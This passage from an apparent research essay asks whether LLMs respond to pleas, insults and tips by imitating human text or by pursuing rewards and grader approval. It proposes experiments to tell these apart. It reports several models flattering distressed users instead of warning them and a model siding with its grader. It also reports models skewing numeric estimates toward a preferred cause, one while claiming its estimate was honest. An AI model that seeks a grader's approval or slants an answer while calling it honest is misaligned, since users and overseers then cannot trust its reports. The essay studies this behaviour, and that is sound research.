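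This explanation fits several results on emotional wording. It predicts little effect on exam questions, because an assistant should try to choose the right option whatever the stakes, and larger effects on open-ended work, where the assistant has to decide how thorough to be. It also fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that stressing the need for good work improved essays, while promising an outcome the model preferred did not.

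Users' stated needs do less to explain why models give bad advice. In the study by Shin and colleagues, distressed users needed a frank warning about their plans at least as much as calm users did, yet most of the models encouraged the distressed users more. Imitation of human sympathy or a learned tendency to please would explain this better. Stated needs may explain the extra care in some answers, but not every effect of emotion.

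Responding to a user's needs is also hard to distinguish from seeking a rater's approval. If raters reward answers that suit the user's situation, a model that tries to help the user and one that tries to please the rater will both write a fuller answer after a plea. They would behave differently only if they predicted that the user and the rater wanted different things.

### Predictions for pleas, insults and tips

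These are the simplest predictions of each explanation:

| Explanation | Plea about a career | Insult | Promised tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model imitates human text | The kind of answer that usually follows such pleas | The kind of reply that insults usually get, such as a curt or defensive one | The kind of answer that usually follows an offer of payment |
| The model wants money | No effect | No effect | Better work, especially for larger sums, if it believes the offer |
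| The model seeks approval from its grader | More care, if graders have rewarded it in similar cases | A calm answer or a refusal, whichever graders have preferred | Little effect, unless the tip seems to reveal what the grader wants |
| The assistant character wants to please or earn | More effort | An attempt to placate the user, or less effort if the character takes offense | More effort, if the character cares about pay |
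| Stated needs guide a cooperative assistant | More care where the task leaves room for it | Little effect, unless the insult includes a useful complaint | A little more care, if the offer seems serious |

A plea could produce a fuller answer under every explanation except the desire for money. Replies to insults distinguish the explanations somewhat better, because a hostile reply is easy to explain as imitation but hard to explain as an attempt to win approval. GPT-3.5 and Swallow-70B both gave hostile replies to insults in Japanese, so imitation probably explains at least some reactions to rudeness. Refusals are more ambiguous, because people refuse to help those who insult them, and raters may also have rewarded models for refusing.

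## Which experiments can tell the two explanations apart?

The most useful experiments would change what a model believes its grader rewards, then check whether its response to a plea changes. Similar effects from pleas and tips are weaker evidence, because a model that seeks approval could respond to both in the same way. In games, models often give up points to punish unfairness, but the points may not act as a reward for them. Promised rewards for good work have had little effect, although a promised donation can shift a model's estimate when the donation depends on that estimate.

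### How much a resemblance is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the argument from resemblance:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(likeness | imitation) / P(likeness | reward pursuit)

The prior odds are how much more probable the imitation account seemed than the reward account before anyone compared pleas with tips, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterward. The fraction compares how probable similar effects were under each account.

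Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two explanations start out equally probable, and that similar effects have an 80% chance of appearing under imitation but only a 10% chance under reward pursuit. Observing similar effects would then raise the probability of imitation to about 89% (odds of 8 to 1). If the chance under reward pursuit were 50% instead, the probability would rise only to about 62% (odds of 1.6 to 1).

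The lower figure suits a model that wants money, since a plea doesn't offer any. The higher one suits a model that seeks approval. Someone could start by giving imitation a probability of 50% and each kind of reward pursuit 25%. After learning that the effects are alike, they should raise imitation to about 73%, lower the desire for money to 5%, and leave the desire for approval nearly unchanged at 23%.

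The calculation also leaves out another explanation, that the model is a cooperative assistant and treats stakes as information about what the user needs. If this explanation predicts the likeness as well as imitation does, the likeness isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Why two near-zero effects look alike

Prompts that have almost no effect will give similar scores under almost any theory. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 94.97% of the school mathematics problems without an emotional opening. With one, it solved between 94.62% (surprise) and 95.42% (sadness). This similarity isn't evidence that surprise and sadness affect the model through the same mechanism, because an unemotional opening, such as a remark about the weather, would probably have given a similar score.

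The experiment by Belotti and colleagues is an even clearer example. Average accuracy was 68.5% with neutral instructions and stayed within half a point of that when the prompt promised payment or said there was none. The two statements gave similar results, presumably because neither had much effect.

In the invented example, similar near-zero effects from both sentences might have a 95% chance under imitation and a 90% chance under reward pursuit. A reader who started with even odds would then give imitation a probability of 51%. The resemblance is informative only if both sentences have an effect that a placebo sentence doesn't. It would be more informative if they also changed results on the same tasks in the same direction and had no effect on the same other tasks.

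### Paying to punish unfairness

Another approach is to compare how feelings and payoffs affect choices. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had four models and 1,017 people play a game about fairness. In each of 60 rounds, the player saw someone divide 30 points with a partner, either equally or keeping more for themselves, up to 20. The player had 10 points and could give up a preset number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Before choosing, the player rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how strongly.

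The team trained a program to predict each choice from the unfairness, the cost and the two ratings. They then calculated how much emotion and cost had contributed to its predictions. A positive number means that the factor pushed toward punishment:

| Player | Emotion | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.189 | −0.286 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.079 | +0.142 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.444 | −0.091 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.556 | −0.182 |
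| o3-mini | 0.567 | −0.229 |

Emotion had more weight in three of the models' decisions than in people's, and cost had less. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment was more expensive. The exact weights are uncertain because unfair divisions also led to unpleasant emotion ratings, which makes the effects of unfairness and emotion hard to separate.

All four models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped as soon as the division became slightly unfair, at 16 points to 14, and then stayed high, whereas people punished more as the unfairness grew.

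Liu and colleagues also found that the models and people punished more when they had to rate their feelings before choosing. For three of the models, the increase was larger than for people. As a control, some people solved a mathematics problem on the same kind of grid instead, and they punished less than those who rated their feelings. The team reported this control only for people, so any extra step before the choice might explain some of the models' increase.

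This experiment doesn't rule out patterns in the training text as the explanation, although the team argues that it does. People who have just described their anger often act on it, and a model could learn this from human writing. The instructions also gave each copy of a model the age, gender and psychological test scores of a real participant, so imitating a person was part of the task.

However, the models did not imitate the human players very accurately. As punishment became more expensive, emotion affected people's choices less but affected those of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 more. This may be because people condemn unfairness in writing more readily than they pay to punish it, and the models learned from the writing.

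Results from other games are similar. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* reports that a 2024 study by Mozikov and colleagues found that assigning emotions to models changed how they played cooperation and bargaining games. However, that study tested how models act out an emotion they have been given, not how they respond to someone else's plea.

### What ignoring a payoff shows

The models in *Outraged AI* gave up points to punish unfairness, which a player who cared only about points would never do. But this doesn't show that they were imitating people. Each point was worth a hundredth of a yuan to the human participants and nothing to a model. A model that sought approval might also punish unfairness because it predicted that graders would like fairness.

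Even without an emotional prompt, models can choose options that earn them fewer points. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The second player always earns more by defecting, yet GPT-4o often cooperated even after the first player had defected. It cooperated much more than people did in the same games. GPT-4o was therefore neither maximizing points nor copying typical human play. Post-training that rewards agreeable answers could explain its cooperation.

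A model's apparent preferences can also depend on how researchers measure them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from single decisions and from strategic games. The single decisions suggested more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than the games did. Points in one game are therefore a poor guide to a model's general preferences.

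A better test would first train a model with its game points as the training reward, then have another player plead for mercy when granting it would lose the model points. If the model still gave up points, the plea would have outweighed a reward that had shaped the model's behavior. Even then, the model might be following a habit from earlier training rather than pursuing a goal.

### Emotional agents in negotiations

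Negotiations between AI agents offer a more realistic conflict, because an agent can lose a good price by reacting emotionally. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had five models bargain as buyers and sellers over 350 products. They gave each agent one of five emotions or none, and tested all 36 buyer-seller combinations.

Buyers with the happy instructions reached a deal in 28.91% of negotiations, compared with 15.33% for neutral buyers and 0.39% for angry ones. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, which probably helps explain why all the rates were low. Sellers cut their prices about three times as steeply for angry buyers as for happy ones, but the angry buyers still rejected a deal in 87% of negotiations. Fearful buyers rarely reached a deal, but when they did, their average discount was 17.4%, compared with 10.1% for happy buyers.

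The angry buyers gave up nearly every chance of a discount, but the prompt told each agent to show its emotion throughout and usually described how to behave as well. Luca and colleagues found consistent results when they gave only the name of the emotion. An agent told to be angry may reject offers because it is following instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models imitate people or pursue rewards when they receive a plea.

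*EvoEmo* (2025) uses a more suitable setup, pairing an emotional buyer with a seller that has no emotional instructions. Any difference in how the seller bargains must then come from the buyer's messages. But lowering the price for an angry buyer could be a sensible way to save the sale. To remove that motive, researchers could tell the seller that the buyer has to buy and will accept any price within a stated budget. A plea would then give the seller no financial reason to lower the price.

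### Comparing the details with human behavior

If models imitate people, their reactions should match human reactions in detail. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reviews how emotions change people's choices in seven types of game. Before running an experiment, researchers could use these human results to predict which emotion should change a model's play in each game, and in which direction. A few matches would be weak evidence of imitation, but a close match across many emotions and games would be hard to explain as reward pursuit.

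The study of motivation by Nahum and colleagues contains two partial tests of this kind. In the first, 162 people rated how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do various tasks. The models' own ratings correlated with the expectations for people (0.47) and for AI systems (0.39), although the two sets of expectations were not clearly related. For example, people expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, and the models reported high motivation to do it. This suggests that some of what models say about motivation comes from human writing, but it doesn't show what drives their work. In the second, promising the models money raised the motivation they reported but did not reliably improve their work.

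The second test compares gains with losses. People tend to work harder to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount, whereas a model that only maximized money would treat the two alike. Nahum and colleagues found that threatening a loss of money increased reported motivation and effort more than promising $1,000 did, in every model except Llama 3.1. This resembles the human pattern, but the two messages also differed in other wording, which could also explain the result.

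### A payment for a worse answer

Most tips reward what the user already wants, so a tip could improve the answer through the promised money or by hinting that quality matters. Researchers could separate these effects by offering payment for an answer the user doesn't want. For example, a user could ask for an accurate estimate while a third party promises the model $200 for a high one. A model that pursues money should raise its estimate, and raise it further for a larger sum. A model that pursues approval should stay accurate if it expects its grader to reward accuracy. The imitation explanation fits either result, because some people would take the bribe and others would refuse it.

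In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with donations. They asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good cause's side about half the time.

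The estimates of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the side that would help the good cause about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. In one example, where an estimate below 40 million spots would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and revised its figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Its summarized reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was giving an honest estimate.

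This shows that mentioning a consequence in a prompt can change the answer, even when the user has asked for accuracy. But the donation went to a cause, not to the model. A conscientious character would care about the cause, so imitation could explain the result, as could values the model acquired in post-training. The bias was also among the largest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 meters naked.

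Betley and colleagues also found signs that models work harder for outcomes they like. They told models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Models tended to try more times for recipients they had said they liked more, with correlations ranging from 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8. The experiment was exploratory, and the recipients differed in many ways besides how much the models liked them.

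This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models didn't write better essays for outcomes they preferred. The conflict may be due to the different models, but the tasks may also explain it. Changing an estimate or retrying a payment directly helps bring about the outcome. A better essay helps only if it wins the competition, and the model already has instructions to write a good one.

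### Placebo sentences and unusual payments

To measure the effects of pleas and tips, researchers could add two sentences to every prompt. The first would be either a plea or a placebo, and the second either an offer of a tip or another placebo. All four combinations would have the same length, so any differences in the model's responses would come from the content of the sentences.

In the earlier example of careful and casual exchanges, a plea or a tip alone could raise the chance of a long answer from 39% to 47%. If the plea and the tip were independent clues, using both would raise it to about 54%. A smaller combined effect would suggest that they convey much the same information. This design would show whether the two effects are alike but not what causes them, because a model could use that information either to imitate people or to score well with a grader.

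Belotti and colleagues ran part of this design. They tested a sentence promising payment and a sentence denying it, but not a plea. The denial works as a rough placebo for the promise, since both add a statement about money.

Researchers could also offer the model something no human would want, such as a higher training score for its answer. Human writing contains many offers of money but few like this, so under the simplest imitation account the offer should have little effect. A model that pursues training reward should respond more to the score than to $200, provided it treated the offer as real. The experiment would need a meaningless payment as a control, because an odd offer might affect the answer just by being odd. Even with that control, a model might respond to the score because it is imitating stories about AI systems that seek reward.

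Zhou and Ackerman tested a related idea by offering models outcomes that the models had ranked highly. Across 8,400 judged pairs of entries, the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is not clearly different from chance. So tips probably don't fail just because money is the wrong reward. But most of the outcomes, such as saving lives, were things that people want too, and none was a score used in the model's own training.

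### Kept and broken promises

Repeating the offer would test whether the model treats a tip as a real promise. In each conversation, a user could promise $200 for each of ten tasks. The user would report paying after each task in half the conversations, and admit there was never any money in the other half.

If the tip had the same effect after nine broken promises as after nine kept ones, its wording would probably be the cause. If the effect faded after broken promises, both accounts could explain it. A model that pursued money would respond less to offers that no longer predicted payment, and a model that imitated people would write as a cheated worker does. Quality could also fall because the conversation had become hostile, so some conversations should include a broken promise about something else, such as sending the next task on time.

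### Changing what the model believes

A stronger design would leave the prompt alone and change the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did this by training copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader preferred. The same method could teach one copy that AI systems receive the payments users promise them and another that they never do. Researchers would then calculate:

pay gap = effect of a tip in the first copy − effect of a tip in the second copy

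If models respond to tips only because similar words precede careful answers in human text, the gap should be close to zero. If they want the money, the gap should be large for tips and absent for pleas. But a model playing a character who believed in the payments might also work harder for them. A gap would therefore show that the offer affected the model's behavior, but not whether the model or the character wanted the money.

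A more direct test of approval-seeking would give two copies of a model different beliefs about graders and users. One copy would learn that graders reward extra care after an emotional appeal while users dislike it, and the other would learn the reverse. If emotional appeals work by imitation, both copies should respond to "This is very important to my career" in about the same way. If the model seeks its grader's approval, only the first copy should take more care. If it is trying to help its user, only the second copy should take more care.

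This design is promising because the grader's preferences had a large effect in the experiment on broken promises, where the late version of o3 sided with its grader. It would also keep the emotional wording identical, so researchers would not need a placebo sentence to interpret the difference between the copies. The main risk is that the documents would teach the model a habit of responding to pleas in a certain way, so they should describe the grader's general attitude to emotional appeals and give no examples of answers.

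### Tracing answers to training documents

The imitation explanation is about where the behavior came from, so researchers could also look for its source in the training data. Influence functions estimate how much a given training document raised the probability of a given answer. If a tip works by imitation, documents in which people offer payment and receive careful work should influence the answer more when the prompt offers a tip than when it doesn't. If the effect comes from post-training, the answers scored during post-training should have more influence.

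These estimates are approximate, and a small effect could come from millions of documents that each have a tiny influence. Removing documents from the training data would give clearer evidence. Researchers could train two small models on the same text, except that the first model's data would leave out every document where an offer of payment is followed by an answer, and the second's would leave out the same number of unrelated documents. If models respond to tips because they imitate human text, the first model should respond less to them. However, small models may not respond to tips at all.

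### How many questions a test needs

Most published tests are too small to compare effects of about one percentage point. For two independent sets of questions, the number needed in each set is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size). Detecting a rise from 85% to 86% therefore takes about 20,000 questions per condition.

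If researchers measure a tip and a plea each against its own placebo, they would need about 40,000 questions in each of the four conditions to detect a one-point difference between the two effects. If the tip and the plea share one placebo, its score cancels out, and researchers can compare the two prompts directly with 20,000 questions each.

Asking the same questions with both prompts reduces these numbers, because questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times no longer add noise. Only the questions whose result changes matter. If d is the share of questions that change in either direction, the number needed is roughly:

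n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the second prompt corrects 3% of the answers and makes another 2% wrong, for a net gain of one point. Then d is 5%, and about 3,900 questions are enough. If d is 10% and the net gain is the same, the test needs about 7,800. If the two answers to each question were unrelated, d would be about 25%, and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

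By this standard, the 298 exam questions in the Wharton study of tips are far too few to detect a one-point effect. Belotti and colleagues collected 3,680 answers for each version of their instructions, which is still too few, and the answers came from only eight kinds of task.

Larger effects are much easier to study. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, entries written after an exhortation won 76.8% of comparisons. About 25 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect an effect that large, whereas detecting a true win rate of 51.2% would take nearly 14,000. Researchers who want to explain why emotional wording works should therefore start where it has a clear effect, such as in the advice models give to distressed users. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader in that setting would be a more practical test than looking for another one-point change on an exam.
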